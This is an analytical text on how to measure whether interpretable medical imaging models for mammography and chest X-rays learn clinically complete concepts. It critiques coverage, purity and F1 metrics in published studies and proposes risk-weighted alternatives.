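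A developer can at least measure what a side channel contributes by training the model with and without it. A large difference in accuracy suggests that the named concepts omit something predictive. In Marcinkevičs and colleagues' synthetic data, the difference shrank as the concept list approached completeness. A small difference is less informative, for the same reason as when M occurred in 1% of patients. If the missing finding were named, for instance by searching the medical literature for candidates, the clinician could check it like any other concept.

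## Automatic scoring of learned concepts against mammography lexicons

BI-RADS names the breast imaging findings that a model's learned concepts might lack, and some public image collections record which BI-RADS terms apply to each lesion. A program can use such a collection to compare what a model has learned with the lexicon, without a clinician having to inspect the model. Pathak and colleagues did this for prototypes in 2024, and *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for the individual neurons of a network without prototypes. Both studies found gaps, but the size of the gaps depends heavily on how the program counts.

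### Matching prototypes to lesions

Pathak and colleagues trained three prototype models to tell benign mammograms from malignant ones. They used ProtoPNet, which is the oldest, BRAIxProtoPNet++ and PIP-Net. BRAIxProtoPNet++ adds a second network that processes the whole image, and takes each prototype from a different training image to make the set more varied. PIP-Net's training can reduce the weights of unneeded prototypes to zero, which leaves fewer prototypes to inspect.

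Pathak and colleagues scored prototypes from models trained on CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of scanned film mammograms from 1,566 patients. Lee, Gimenez and colleagues (2017) standardised the collection in *A curated mammography data set for use in computer-aided detection and diagnosis* so that researchers could compare methods on the same images. Pathak and colleagues also trained the models on two other datasets, but only CBIS-DDSM has annotated shapes, margins and calcification patterns.

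For each prototype, the program finds the 10 training images in which the prototype is most strongly present. In each image it cuts out the best-matching patch, a square of 130 by 130 pixels from an image of 1,536 by 768. It then checks whether the patch contains the centre of a lesion that annotators have outlined. If it does, the patch takes on that lesion's category. The prototype as a whole gets the most frequent category among its 10 patches. These matches determine relevance (a single patch on a lesion is enough) and coverage, as well as two further scores:

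- Purity of a prototype = patches in its most frequent category ÷ 10
- Uniqueness = different categories among the relevant prototypes ÷ relevant prototypes

Suppose four of a prototype's ten patches centre on irregular, spiculated masses, two on oval, circumscribed masses and four on normal tissue. The prototype is relevant, represents irregular, spiculated masses and has a purity of 0.4. If nine patches showed normal tissue and one showed an irregular, spiculated mass, purity would fall to 0.1, but the prototype would still be relevant and the category would count as covered.

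### How 15 kinds of mass become 70

For uniqueness and coverage, a mass category is a combination of shape and margin, such as "oval, circumscribed". A calcification category combines morphology (the form of the individual specks) with distribution (how they are arranged in the breast), such as "pleomorphic, segmental". Pathak and colleagues counted 132 categories in CBIS-DDSM, 70 for masses and 62 for calcifications.

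The lexicon alone would give far fewer than the dataset's 70 mass categories. The International Agency for Research on Cancer's *Atlas of breast cancer early detection* lists three mass shapes, which makes 15 combinations with the five margin types. The dataset has more because its annotators sometimes joined several terms in one label. For example, the first record shown in *CBIS-DDSM Mammography Dataset*, a post on the blog Notes by Lex, has the shape "irregular–architectural distortion". Some labels also use terms from outside the five margin types, such as "ill-defined". A model with one prototype for each of the 15 combinations would therefore represent every mass in the lexicon's terms, but cover at most 15 of the 70 categories, or 21%.

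The 132 categories also omit mass density, the third property in IARC's atlas, and the associated features listed by Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, such as skin thickening, nipple retraction and enlarged lymph nodes in the armpit. *Visualizing the Invisible* (2026), which tests a display aid for mammograms, follows BI-RADS in sorting lesions into masses, calcifications, asymmetry and architectural distortion (tissue pulled out of its normal pattern), but the 132 categories cover only the first two. And according to The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts the dataset, a mammographer removed 254 images in which a mass was not clearly visible. So a model that covered all 132 categories would represent the shape, margin and calcification patterns of fairly visible lesions.

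### Two runs of the calculation

Pathak and colleagues give the counts for one training run of each of two models. The table adds the scores that follow from them.

| | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes in use | 400 | 48 |
| Relevant prototypes | 135 | 16 |
| Relevance | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Different categories | 33 | 10 |
| Uniqueness | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Coverage (of 132) | 0.25 | 0.08 |

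About a third of the prototypes are relevant in both runs, and PIP-Net repeats itself much less. BRAIxProtoPNet++ still has three times the coverage, because it has eight times as many prototypes. The definitions make this unavoidable. Multiplying them out gives

coverage = prototypes in use × relevance × uniqueness ÷ 132

so a developer can raise coverage just by adding prototypes, provided that some of the new ones hit new categories. The formula also sets a ceiling. Even if all 48 of PIP-Net's prototypes had been relevant and different, its coverage could not have exceeded 48/132, or 0.36. The 11 prototypes of Barnett and colleagues' model, which a radiologist could study in a few minutes, could never score above 0.08.

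The ceiling is partly fair, since a model with 11 prototypes can't show a clinician 132 different things. But a single prototype could respond to irregular masses whatever their margin, and the program would count it as covering only one combination. Coverage also doesn't reflect the drawbacks of having many prototypes. All 400 of BRAIxProtoPNet++'s prototypes contribute to every prediction, half positively and half negatively, whereas PIP-Net uses 27 on average. A clinician who sees the three strongest matches for a patient may never see the one prototype that covers a rare finding.

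### Coverage beside accuracy

Averaged over three training runs on CBIS-DDSM, the models scored as follows.

| Model | Prototypes in use | Relevance | Coverage | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 400 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| BRAIxProtoPNet++ | 400 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| PIP-Net | 90 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The two best ordinary networks, ConvNext and GMIC, each reached an AUROC of 0.80, and a third, EfficientNet, reached 0.76. All three prototype models use image features from ConvNext, so it is a natural baseline for them. ProtoPNet achieved 90% of ConvNext's above-chance AUROC and covered 12% of the categories.

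The three models rank in the same order by coverage and AUROC, but three are too few to establish a trend. BRAIxProtoPNet++ has twice ProtoPNet's coverage, but its AUROC is only two points higher, about as much as AUROC varies between runs of the same model. The standard deviation of PIP-Net's coverage (0.08) is nearly as large as its mean (0.10). A developer could not tell from an AUROC of 0.77 whether a model covered a tenth of the lexicon or a quarter. On CMMD, BRAIxProtoPNet++ had a higher AUROC than all three ordinary networks (0.86 against 0.84 for the best of them), but its coverage there is unknown because this Chinese collection lacks these annotations.

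A model can have high accuracy and low coverage because the diagnosis has only two answers. It doesn't have to tell 132 kinds of lesion apart to choose the right answer, and a few common kinds may decide most cases. Prototypes that match no lesion may also contribute to accuracy. They make up about two-thirds of each model's list, and by definition they have non-zero weights. When Pathak and colleagues looked at the patches, they found prototypes of normal tissue, black background and the edge of the image, and several near-identical ones of the chest muscle. These prototypes might reflect something real about the surrounding tissue, or they might be shortcuts.

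Another of their scores measures whether a model associates its prototypes with the expected class. If most lesions in a category are malignant, a prototype for that category should count towards "malignant". The share of relevant prototypes whose largest weight goes to the expected class was 0.52 for ProtoPNet, 0.61 for BRAIxProtoPNet++ and 0.65 for PIP-Net. Pathak and colleagues conclude that most relevant prototypes are associated with the correct class. With two classes, though, random assignment would give about 0.5, so ProtoPNet's result is hard to distinguish from chance. Coverage doesn't measure class association, so a prototype of irregular, spiculated masses would cover its category even if it counted as evidence of a benign lesion.

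### How much a single match proves

One patch in 10 is a lenient threshold. Each patch covers 1.4% of the image, so if a prototype's 10 patches fell at random and each image had one lesion, the chance that at least one patch contained a lesion's centre would be 13%. Lesions lie inside the breast, as do most of the patches that match a prototype. If the breast fills half the image and the patches fall at random within it, the chance rises to 25%. The measured relevance of the three models is 28% to 36%.

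The purity scores suggest that luck is not the whole explanation. A prototype that was relevant by luck would usually have a single match and a purity of about 0.1. For the coarsest distinction, mass against calcification, average purity was 0.37 for ProtoPNet, 0.31 for PIP-Net and 0.22 for BRAIxProtoPNet++, so relevant prototypes have, on average, two to four patches on lesions of one type. But these averages may combine a few strong prototypes with many that have a single match. BRAIxProtoPNet++ has the highest coverage but the lowest purity. At least 56% of its relevant prototypes' patches miss every lesion, because there are only two lesion types and the less frequent one can account for at most another 22% of patches.

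Chance hits also raise coverage easily because they scatter over many categories. By the more cautious estimate of 13%, a model with 400 random prototypes would have about 54 relevant ones. If those fell into 33 different categories, the model's coverage would equal that of BRAIxProtoPNet++. Scoring randomly placed patches the same way would show how much of the 0.25 is due to chance, and requiring, say, five matching patches out of 10 would remove most of the chance hits.

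For rare categories, the procedure errs in the opposite direction. *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography* (2026) reports 1,670 mass images and 1,880 calcification images in the dataset, an average of 24 per mass category and 30 per calcification category. In practice, lesions are very unevenly distributed across categories. Among the 51 cancers in *Mammographic parameters as predictors of molecular subtype of breast cancer*, 38 were irregular masses and two were round. If a category has only three examples in the training images, even a perfect prototype for it can match only three of its ten patches, and the other seven will show something else. If four of those seven show a similar-looking but more common lesion, the program gives the prototype that lesion's label and records the rare category as missing.

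A patch can also match for the wrong reason. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports cleaning the same dataset before training a ProtoPNet on it, because some images had annotation spots next to or inside the mass. A prototype that had learned to recognise these spots would select a patch containing a lesion, and the program would count the lesion's category as covered. Pathak and colleagues also caution that areas outside a displayed patch can influence how strongly it matches.

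### Giving each category a weight

Coverage counts all 132 categories equally. A developer could instead weight each category and divide the total weight of the covered categories by the total weight of all categories. How much this changes the score depends on the weights, as illustrated by a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 lesions in four categories.

| Category | Lesions | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
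| A: round, circumscribed mass | 500 | 10 (2%) |
| B: irregular, spiculated mass | 300 | 270 (90%) |
| C: oval, obscured mass | 180 | 18 (10%) |
| D: fine linear, segmental calcification | 20 | 15 (75%) |

The next table gives the coverage of three models under four weightings. The categories are weighted equally, then in proportion to their number of lesions, their number of cancers, and the risk that a lesion in the category is malignant.

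| Model covers | Equal | Lesions | Cancers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| B and D | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| A, B and C | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

Equal weights give the same score to a model that covers the two mostly harmless categories and one that covers the two dangerous ones. Weighting by the number of lesions is worse, because it scores the first model higher. Weighting by the number of cancers ranks the two correctly, but it gives the third model 0.95 even though that model has no concept for a kind of calcification that is malignant three times out of four. Only the risk weights make that gap obvious. Like predictive completeness, weighting by lesions or cancers barely penalizes a model for lacking concepts for rare findings.

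The drawback of risk weights is that they give almost no weight to signs of a benign lesion, although recognising one can spare a patient a biopsy. Radiopaedia describes masses that contain fat as almost always benign, which makes fat about as informative as spiculation. It might be better to weight each finding by how far it moves the odds of cancer in either direction, similar to the log-odds differences that Ma and Gilhuijs used as starting weights for their descriptors. Even then, a benign-looking category would need some weight for its exceptions, because several cancers, including mucinous and medullary carcinomas, can appear as round, well-defined masses, according to IARC's atlas.

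Much of the data for such a score already exists. According to the survey *Mammography Datasets for Neural Networks*, CBIS-DDSM includes the pathology result for each finding and a rating of its subtlety. Subtlety could also be a weight if the model is meant to help with findings people tend to overlook. But 41% of the lesions in CBIS-DDSM are malignant, far more than in a screening programme, so risks calculated from it would be too high for screening. Many of the 132 categories also have too few lesions for a reliable estimate.

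Published figures cover single descriptors better than combinations. Shetty reports in *Mammographic Signs of Breast Cancer* that 73% of masses with an irregular shape turn out to be cancer, as do 74% of calcifications in a segmental distribution and 68% of those in a linear one. A developer could use these figures to score descriptors separately and avoid scoring the 132 combinations.

A developer could also weight descriptors by how much a model's performance falls when it is retrained without them. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes retraining a model after removing one group of BI-RADS descriptors at a time. The AUROC fell every time, by up to 5.4%. These weights would undervalue a finding that usually occurs with another on the list, because the model can use the other finding instead.

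### Labelling neurons from a vocabulary

Later scoring schemes for prototypes don't settle the weighting problem, since they measure other things. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) applies 22 metrics to ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a third model, using pictures of birds, cars and animals. Its "output-completeness" metric tests whether the highlighted area contains all the pixels that matter to a prototype, by adding noise outside the area and checking whether the match changes. That would help with the doubt about displayed patches, but it doesn't use a list of findings. Harmanani and colleagues had a radiologist score explanations against BI-RADS, but their concept score divides the number of correctly interpreted concepts by the number the model predicted, so an omitted concept can't lower it.

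*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* is closer to a coverage measure. Salahuddin and colleagues compiled a vocabulary of 763 words and phrases with two expert radiologists. Of these, 369 concern mammography and come from BI-RADS, the findings and machine-generated reports of a public dataset, and the radiologists. The other 394 are everyday English words for materials, objects, colours and things in nature. The network under study is the image encoder of Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms paired with reports.

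To label a neuron, the program first uses Mammo-CLIP to score how similar each mammogram in a test collection is to each phrase in the vocabulary. It then records how strongly the neuron responds to each mammogram and selects the 100 with the strongest responses. Finally, it labels the neuron with the phrase that best fits those 100 images, after correcting for phrases that fit all mammograms well. A phrase counts as learned in a layer if its match with the neurons is at least as good as the average over all neurons and phrases in that layer.

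By this standard, the network had learned 298 of the 763 concepts. It had learned 240 of the mammographic concepts (65%) and missed 129. The other 58 it had learned are everyday words, about 15% of those on the list. Most of these everyday matches are probably spurious, although a colour word might describe something visible in a mammogram. Some of the 240 mammographic matches are probably spurious too.

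All five of the top labels for one neuron contain the word "calcification", and all five of its top images show calcifications, so the labels are broadly right. A radiologist confirmed three of them in the images. Of the other two, "secretory calcification" was not visible, and "stable calcification" can't be judged from a single examination because it means no change since an earlier one. Another neuron, which responds to breast implants, got the label "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms can't show. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the method sometimes matches a keyword and ignores the rest of the phrase.

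The method depends on Mammo-CLIP's ability to connect images with words, but independent evidence casts doubt on that ability for fine distinctions. When Ma and Gilhuijs prompted Mammo-CLIP with the lexicon's descriptors, it detected them no better than chance. Pooling 100 images per neuron should be more robust than classifying single lesions, but the labels for broad findings still deserve more confidence than those for particular margins or calcification types.

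Salahuddin and colleagues also compared the network with a version trained further to detect suspicious calcifications. In the last layer, the retrained version had seven concepts for the form of calcifications that the original lacked, but lacked four that the original had. By a simple count, coverage of calcifications had improved. But the gains included several benign types, such as skin, eggshell and secretory calcifications, and the losses included amorphous calcification, which Salahuddin and colleagues class as malignant, so the same change could have lowered a score weighted by risk. The retrained network's AUROC of 0.975 for detecting suspicious calcifications did not reveal the loss. The researchers caution that the shift may again reflect the keyword "calcification" more than any fine detail.

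### Missing from the network or wrong on the list

Many of the 129 missed concepts were near-duplicates of learned ones, such as "amorphous" beside "amorphous calcification". After Salahuddin and colleagues removed these, 54 distinct concepts remained. They attribute 24 of the 54 to ultrasound or MRI, including "saline", "radial folds" and "subcapsular line", which describe breast implants. A network given only mammograms cannot learn these 24 concepts and does not need them, so these misses are a fault of the reference list.

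The corrections substantially change the measured coverage, even though the network stays the same. Coverage is 65% when all 369 mammographic entries are counted as they stand. Counting near-duplicates of learned concepts as learned raises it to 85% (315 of 369), and also deleting the 24 ultrasound and MRI terms raises it to 91% (315 of 345). Even 91% is uncertain, because the learned concepts include entries like "peri-implant fluid" that, like "saline", don't belong on the list.

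Six of the missed concepts contain the word "architectural" or "distortion". Architectural distortion belongs on the list because it is visible on mammograms, BI-RADS treats it as a lesion type, and Shetty names it among the four classic signs of breast cancer. Salahuddin and colleagues suggest that the network failed to learn it because it is subtle and too rare in the training images.

The network might also have learned architectural distortion without the method detecting it. Salahuddin and colleagues used Mammo-CLIP both as the network under study and as the source of the labels. If its text encoder doesn't match the phrase "architectural distortion" to the right images, no neuron can receive that label, even one that responds only to architectural distortion. A probe like the one Skirzyński and colleagues used for foot shape, trained on images in which radiologists have marked architectural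 distortion, would distinguish between the two explanations. If the probe succeeded, the information would be in the network and the labelling would be at fault. If it failed despite having plenty of examples, the network probably wouldn't have learned the finding.

Comparing a neuron's responses with regions marked on the mammogram is another way to avoid depending on text. Nakka did this for features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from Mammo-CLIP. Seven of the 10 features most associated with suspicious calcification responded strongly inside the outlined areas, but the features for masses matched their outlines poorly. One feature responded to the background whether or not a calcification was present. Nakka tested only suspicious calcification and masses, not architectural distortion.

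The remaining 24 of the 54 missed concepts are neither ultrasound and MRI terms nor forms of architectural distortion, and each would need to be examined in the same way. Because a plain count weights every concept equally, it gives a developer little reason to start with the important missed concepts. Learning all six forms of architectural distortion would raise coverage from 85% by less than two percentage points, while deleting the ultrasound and MRI terms would raise it by six.

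## Comparison with radiology reports and radiologists' own lists

Scoring a model against BI-RADS requires images on which annotators have recorded the lexicon's terms. For chest X-rays, a team from the University of Edinburgh and NHS Lothian used existing radiology reports instead. They asked a radiologist for a list of findings, searched the reports for them, and counted how many of the reported findings a model could identify. The team has built three models this way: ClinicXAI (6 concepts), XpertXAI (17) and XpertCausal (11). All three use MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with their reports.

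### From 28 phrases to six concepts

*Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024) began with a random sample of 100 reports on cancerous and healthy X-rays. A consultant radiologist highlighted the phrases that would matter for a diagnosis by eye, and removing duplicates left 28 concepts. A program then searched the main sections of every report for these phrases, ignored negated ones such as "no nodule", and marked each concept as present or absent, so nobody had to annotate the images. The team's later papers call the model ClinicXAI and cite a revised version of this paper, *Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection*.

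A sample of 100 reports is likely to miss uncommon findings. A phrase that occurs in 1% of reports has a 37% chance of appearing in none of the 100. The radiologist could also highlight only what an earlier radiologist had written down.

With 28 concepts, the model's top-scoring concept captured 27.3% of the concepts in the reports, and its top ten captured 88.1%. The radiologist then grouped the 28 into six: mass, nodule, irregular hilum (where vessels and airways enter the lung), irregular lung tissue, irregular mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and unremarkable. With these six, the top-scoring concept captured 97.1%.

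Rafferty and colleagues attribute the improvement to less redundancy and sparsity in the list. With the longer list, one X-ray's report contained both "mass" and "lung cancer" as separate concepts, so a single displayed concept could capture at most half of them. The model also displayed "hilar mass" for that X-ray, which counted as wrong. Grouping concepts removes such errors, but it also removes distinctions a radiologist might want. Because half the X-rays were healthy and the new list had one healthy concept, a model that always answered "unremarkable" would have captured roughly half of the reported concepts.

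Diagnosis also improved. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of a decision tree that predicts cancer from the concepts rose from 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary network. Neither improvement shows that six concepts are enough, because the same change would raise both scores even if the list were missing something important.

### Seventeen concepts in 20 minutes

In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) extended the method from one disease to five with XpertXAI. A consultant radiologist again highlighted phrases in a sample of reports for each label and grouped them into 17 concepts.

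| Label | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Healthy | Unremarkable |
| Lung cancer | Mass, nodule, irregular hilum, adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), irregular lung tissue |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonitis, consolidation, infection, opacities |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | Effusion, fluid, costophrenic angle, meniscus sign |
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | Absent lung markings, irregular diaphragm |

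The radiologist took about 20 minutes to provide the list, or a little over three minutes per label. Rafferty and colleagues present this as an advantage. They argue that the findings associated with each disease are well understood in medicine, that developers can reuse the list, and that taking the concepts from existing reports minimises bias.

Some concepts on the list add little to the diagnosis they are meant to explain, though. The only concept for cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, which is what the term means. A clinician who doubted the diagnosis would learn nothing from this explanation, but could check one that gave the heart's width relative to the chest's. "Effusion" also repeats its label, and "pneumonitis" and "infection" come close to naming pneumonia.

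The pneumothorax concepts don't include the usual direct sign, a thin line marking the edge of the collapsed lung, unless the radiologist grouped it under another name. "Irregular mediastinum", one of ClinicXAI's six concepts, is also missing. Radiologists check the mediastinum in patients with pneumothorax because a shift to one side can mean the trapped air is under dangerous pressure.

### F1 scores higher than they should be

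Rafferty and colleagues tested XpertXAI and two other systems, XCBs and CXR-LLaVA, on 3,590 X-rays and their reports. XCBs is a concept bottleneck model that learns its concepts from reports without an expert. CXR-LLaVA is a language model that writes a report from an X-ray, and the program then searches that report for the same 17 concepts. In the table, precision is the share of a system's concepts that the radiologist's report also mentions, and recall is the share of the report's concepts that the system captures.

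| System | Precision | Recall | Printed F1 | F1 from precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.82 |
| XCBs | 0.588 | 0.854 | 0.799 | 0.70 |
| CXR-LLaVA | 0.713 | 0.418 | 0.658 | 0.53 |

The last column gives F1 calculated as the usual harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and the printed scores are all higher. The paper doesn't give an averaging method, and the usual ones can't explain the difference. A single concept's F1 is never above the midpoint between its precision and recall. So if all three columns are averages over the same concepts with the same weights, the average F1 can't be above the midpoint between average precision and average recall. Those midpoints are 0.83, 0.72 and 0.57.

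A more obvious case is in the paper's diagnosis results, where the ordinary network's F1 of 0.740 is higher than both its precision (0.555) and its recall (0.731). The recalculated scores seem safer to use. They leave the three systems in the same order but increase XpertXAI's lead over XCBs from 0.04 to 0.13.

Precision and recall aren't fully comparable between systems either. XpertXAI displays its two highest-scoring concepts, but Rafferty and colleagues scored XCBs on the five with the largest absolute values. Including more concepts tends to raise recall and lower precision. XCBs has almost the same recall as XpertXAI and much lower precision, so some of its false positives may come from using five concepts instead of two.

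If every displayed concept counts, XpertXAI's figures imply that the average report mentions about 1.75 of the listed concepts (2 × 0.772 ÷ 0.882), while XCBs' figures imply about 3.4 for the same reports. The five concepts displayed for XCBs can include some with negative scores. The researchers may have counted those differently, but they don't explain their counting in the paper.

### Testing a model on its own vocabulary

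Suppose a report mentions a nodule, a rib fracture and a hardened aorta. The program finds only "nodule", because the list has no concepts for the other two. If XpertXAI displays "nodule", its recall for this patient is 100%, even though its list covers only one of the three findings.

The other two systems get no credit for findings that aren't on the list. If XCBs displays "fracture", a plain comparison with the list counts it as a false positive. If CXR-LLaVA mentions the fracture in its report, the score stays the same because the program doesn't search for it. The recall in the table therefore measures how often the model detects the findings on the radiologist's list, not whether the list includes everything that matters.

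XpertXAI also trained on labels that the same program extracted using the same list. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that their results support the hypothesis that expert input makes a model more interpretable. But the comparison can't separate the benefit of a radiologist's choice of concepts from the benefit of training on the test's vocabulary. A model trained and tested on 17 findings drawn at random from the reports would also have had the second benefit.

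Scoring all three systems against a list by another radiologist, who hadn't seen the first list, would reduce the problem. A simpler check, which needs no model, would be to write down every finding in a new sample of reports and calculate what share of those findings the list includes. That share would measure the list's clinical coverage against reports, as Pathak and colleagues measured coverage against BI-RADS categories.

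### Sixty X-rays and one rater

A radiologist who looks at the X-ray can notice findings that neither the list nor the report includes. Rafferty and colleagues had a radiologist with more than 10 years' experience rate explanations for 40 cancerous and 20 healthy X-rays on a scale from 0 (fully clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully clinically relevant). The explanations came from the three systems already described and from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which produce heat maps of the areas that influenced an ordinary network's output.

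| Explanation | Healthy X-rays | Cancerous X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | Mostly 0 | Mostly 0 |
| CXR-LLaVA's report | Fairly good | Often low |
| XCBs' five concepts | Lower than on cancerous X-rays | Frequently 2 or 3 |
| XpertXAI's two concepts | All 3 | Mostly 3 |

The radiologist's only criticism of XpertXAI was that it sometimes called a mass a nodule, or the reverse. By convention, a nodule measures up to 3 cm and a mass is larger, so some of these errors may involve lesions close to 3 cm.

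The scale measures relevance and includes no instruction to look for omissions. The radiologist still noticed some, commenting that CXR-LLaVA's reports missed small nodules and hilar masses. These omissions may partly explain CXR-LLaVA's low scores, but the scores don't distinguish an omission from an irrelevant statement. For example, one set of XCBs concepts received a 2 because it combined a correct hilar mass with a consolidation that wasn't there.

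The perfect scores on healthy X-rays are a little puzzling. XpertXAI displays two concepts but has only one healthy concept, so the other one displayed must be a sign of disease. Either the radiologist disregarded it or the display left it out, and the paper doesn't explain which.

It is also unclear whether the rater wrote the list. The paper uses "our expert radiologist" for both the person who grouped the concepts and the person who judged the explanations, but never states that they are the same person. If they are, the rater was reading explanations in their own vocabulary. Either way, the rater could tell most of the methods apart, because a heat map, a report and a pair of concepts look different. All 60 X-rays were either cancerous or healthy, so nobody rated the concepts for the other four diseases, including the only concept for cardiomegaly.

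### Linking findings to diseases

For XpertCausal, the team refined the list with a board-certified radiologist and reduced it to 11 concepts. A single concept, "pleural disease", replaced the four for pleural effusion. Among the six labels, cardiac failure replaced cardiomegaly and "suspicious malignancy" replaced lung cancer. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* describes a table the radiologist added, which rates the link between each concept and each label as strong, weak or absent.

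Of the 66 possible links, the radiologist rated 10 as strong, 11 as weak and 45 as absent. Pleural effusion, pneumothorax and cardiac failure each have one strongly linked concept. For cardiac failure, that concept is still an enlarged heart, with weak links to opacities, pleural disease and an irregular hilum or mediastinum. Kerley B lines, short horizontal lines that fluid produces near the edge of the lung, are a textbook sign of cardiac failure but have no concept of their own.

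An ordinary CBM goes from findings to diseases. XpertCausal starts from how diseases produce findings, using a formula called a noisy-OR:

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − strength) for each disease the patient has, all multiplied together

As an invented example, suppose pneumonia produces opacities with a strength of 0.6 and cardiac failure with a strength of 0.3, and the leak is 0.05. A patient with both diseases would show opacities with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 73%. The model learns the strengths from data but can't use a link that the radiologist rated as absent. It makes a diagnosis by applying Bayes' rule to every combination of diseases to find which ones best explain the predicted concepts.

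The leak accounts for findings that no listed disease explains, but nothing in the formula accounts for a disease whose only signs in a patient are unlisted findings. In that case, the calculation can lower the probability of the correct diagnosis. Suppose 10% of patients have cardiac failure, and the heart looks enlarged in 70% of them and in 5% of everyone else. If a patient's heart is of normal size, the probability of cardiac failure falls from 10% to about 3%. If the patient also has clear Kerley B lines, the probability should have risen, but a model with no concept for the lines cannot make that correction.

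On a test set of about 4,000 X-rays, the team compared XpertCausal with XpertXAI, an ordinary network, and a version of XpertCausal that learned all 66 links from data.

| Model | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.711 |
| Links learned from data | 0.763 | 0.685 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary network | 0.683 | 0.612 |

XpertCausal's probabilities were also the best calibrated, with an average error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for XpertXAI. The three concept models use the same network to detect concepts, so the differences between them come from how they get from concepts to diagnoses, a step where the radiologist's links helped.

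These results are weak evidence of whether 11 concepts are enough. XpertCausal's predictive completeness, measured by AUROC, would be 1.6, because its AUROC is further above chance than the full network's. A score above 1 means the full network is a weak reference, so it remains unclear how much a better network could find in the same X-rays. The program also extracts the concepts and the disease labels from the same reports. If a radiologist overlooked an effusion, the report will probably mention neither the finding nor the disease, and a model that misses both will be scored as correct.

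Concept detection was moderate, with an average AUROC of 0.80. It was weakest for consolidation (0.72) and an irregular hilum or mediastinum (0.73), both of which are strongly linked to a disease.

The team also checked how closely each model's links match the radiologist's table. In XpertCausal, links rated as absent have an average strength of exactly zero because the design excludes them, so the version without restrictions is more informative. It learned a strength of 0.46 between pneumothorax and "unremarkable", which means it predicts that at least 46% of X-rays with a pneumothorax will count as unremarkable. The team considers such links clinically implausible correlations in the data, and cites them as an argument for the radiologist's restrictions.

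They could also indicate a problem with the reference. A report on a pneumothorax may describe the heart as unremarkable, and a program that searches for phrases could then label the whole X-ray unremarkable. Or the listed concepts may often be absent from reports on patients with a pneumothorax, which would suggest that the list is incomplete. Forbidding the link improves the model but hides evidence of the problem. Reading a few dozen of the reports behind the link would probably show which explanation is right.

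The paper acknowledges that its concepts and labels "may not capture the full range of clinically relevant findings" in practice, and that one radiologist defined the concepts and the links. It argues that these limitations matter less because the concepts are standard findings and a single radiologist normally writes a report. The team plans larger lists and a formal evaluation by radiologists.

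### A model of margins only

A short list of concepts is easier to judge when its developers state what they left out. Barnett and colleagues designed IAIA-BL, the mammography model with 11 prototypes, to predict malignancy only from the margin of a mass. They chose to leave out shape, although a radiologist had labelled it for each mass. They describe shape as another part of the reasoning a radiologist needs, and present the margin model as a component of a larger framework.

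The training method keeps the model's scope narrow. The part that recognises margins is trained first, then frozen before the last layer is trained on malignancy. This limits leakage into the margin scores, but it also means that two masses with the same margin scores always get the same probability of cancer, however different they look otherwise.

Barnett and colleagues' measure of interpretability has a limit similar to that of the 0–3 ratings. "Activation precision" is the share of a prototype's most active pixels that fall inside the area a radiologist marked as relevant. They deliberately don't calculate the reverse, the share of the marked area that activates the prototype, because one prototype may respond to only part of a margin. That is reasonable for a single prototype, but calculating the reverse share for all the prototypes of a margin type together would reveal any parts of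 the margin that none of them responds to.

*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* later tested IAIA-BL on data from Emory University and the software company iCAD. Testing on new patients can show whether margin recognition transfers between hospitals, but measuring what the model loses by ignoring shape would require adding shape and comparing the two versions.

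### What reports leave out

A radiologist writes a report to answer a clinical question, not to list everything visible in the image. The report may omit normal structures and incidental findings that don't affect treatment, and it can't include findings the radiologist overlooked. ClinicXAI's first list shows some of this selectivity, since 24 of the 28 concepts from the 100 reports indicated cancer and only four indicated a healthy scan. Rafferty and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the content of the reports, because signs of disease matter much more to radiologists than signs of its absence.

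The results for the six grouped concepts suggest that a typical report offers little to compare the model's concepts with. The researchers define accuracy as the share of reported concepts that the model's top concepts capture. If a report mentions two concepts, a single displayed concept can capture at most half of them, so an average of 97.1% per X-ray is possible only if at most about 6% of the reports mention two or more of the six.

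When a report omits a finding, the effect on the score depends on whether the finding is on the list. Suppose an effusion is visible in 100 of 1,000 X-rays and the reports mention 70 of them.

| Model | Effusions detected | Precision against reports | Recall against reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects every visible effusion | 100 | 70% | 100% |
| Detects only those that radiologists report | 70 | 100% | 100% |

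The model that detects the 30 unreported effusions scores lower than the one that detects only the reported effusions. Because the reports also provide the training labels, a model trained on them learns to behave like the lower-quality detector. The unreported effusions may well be the small ones, for which a radiologist would most want help. If effusion weren't on the concept list, neither model would lose points.

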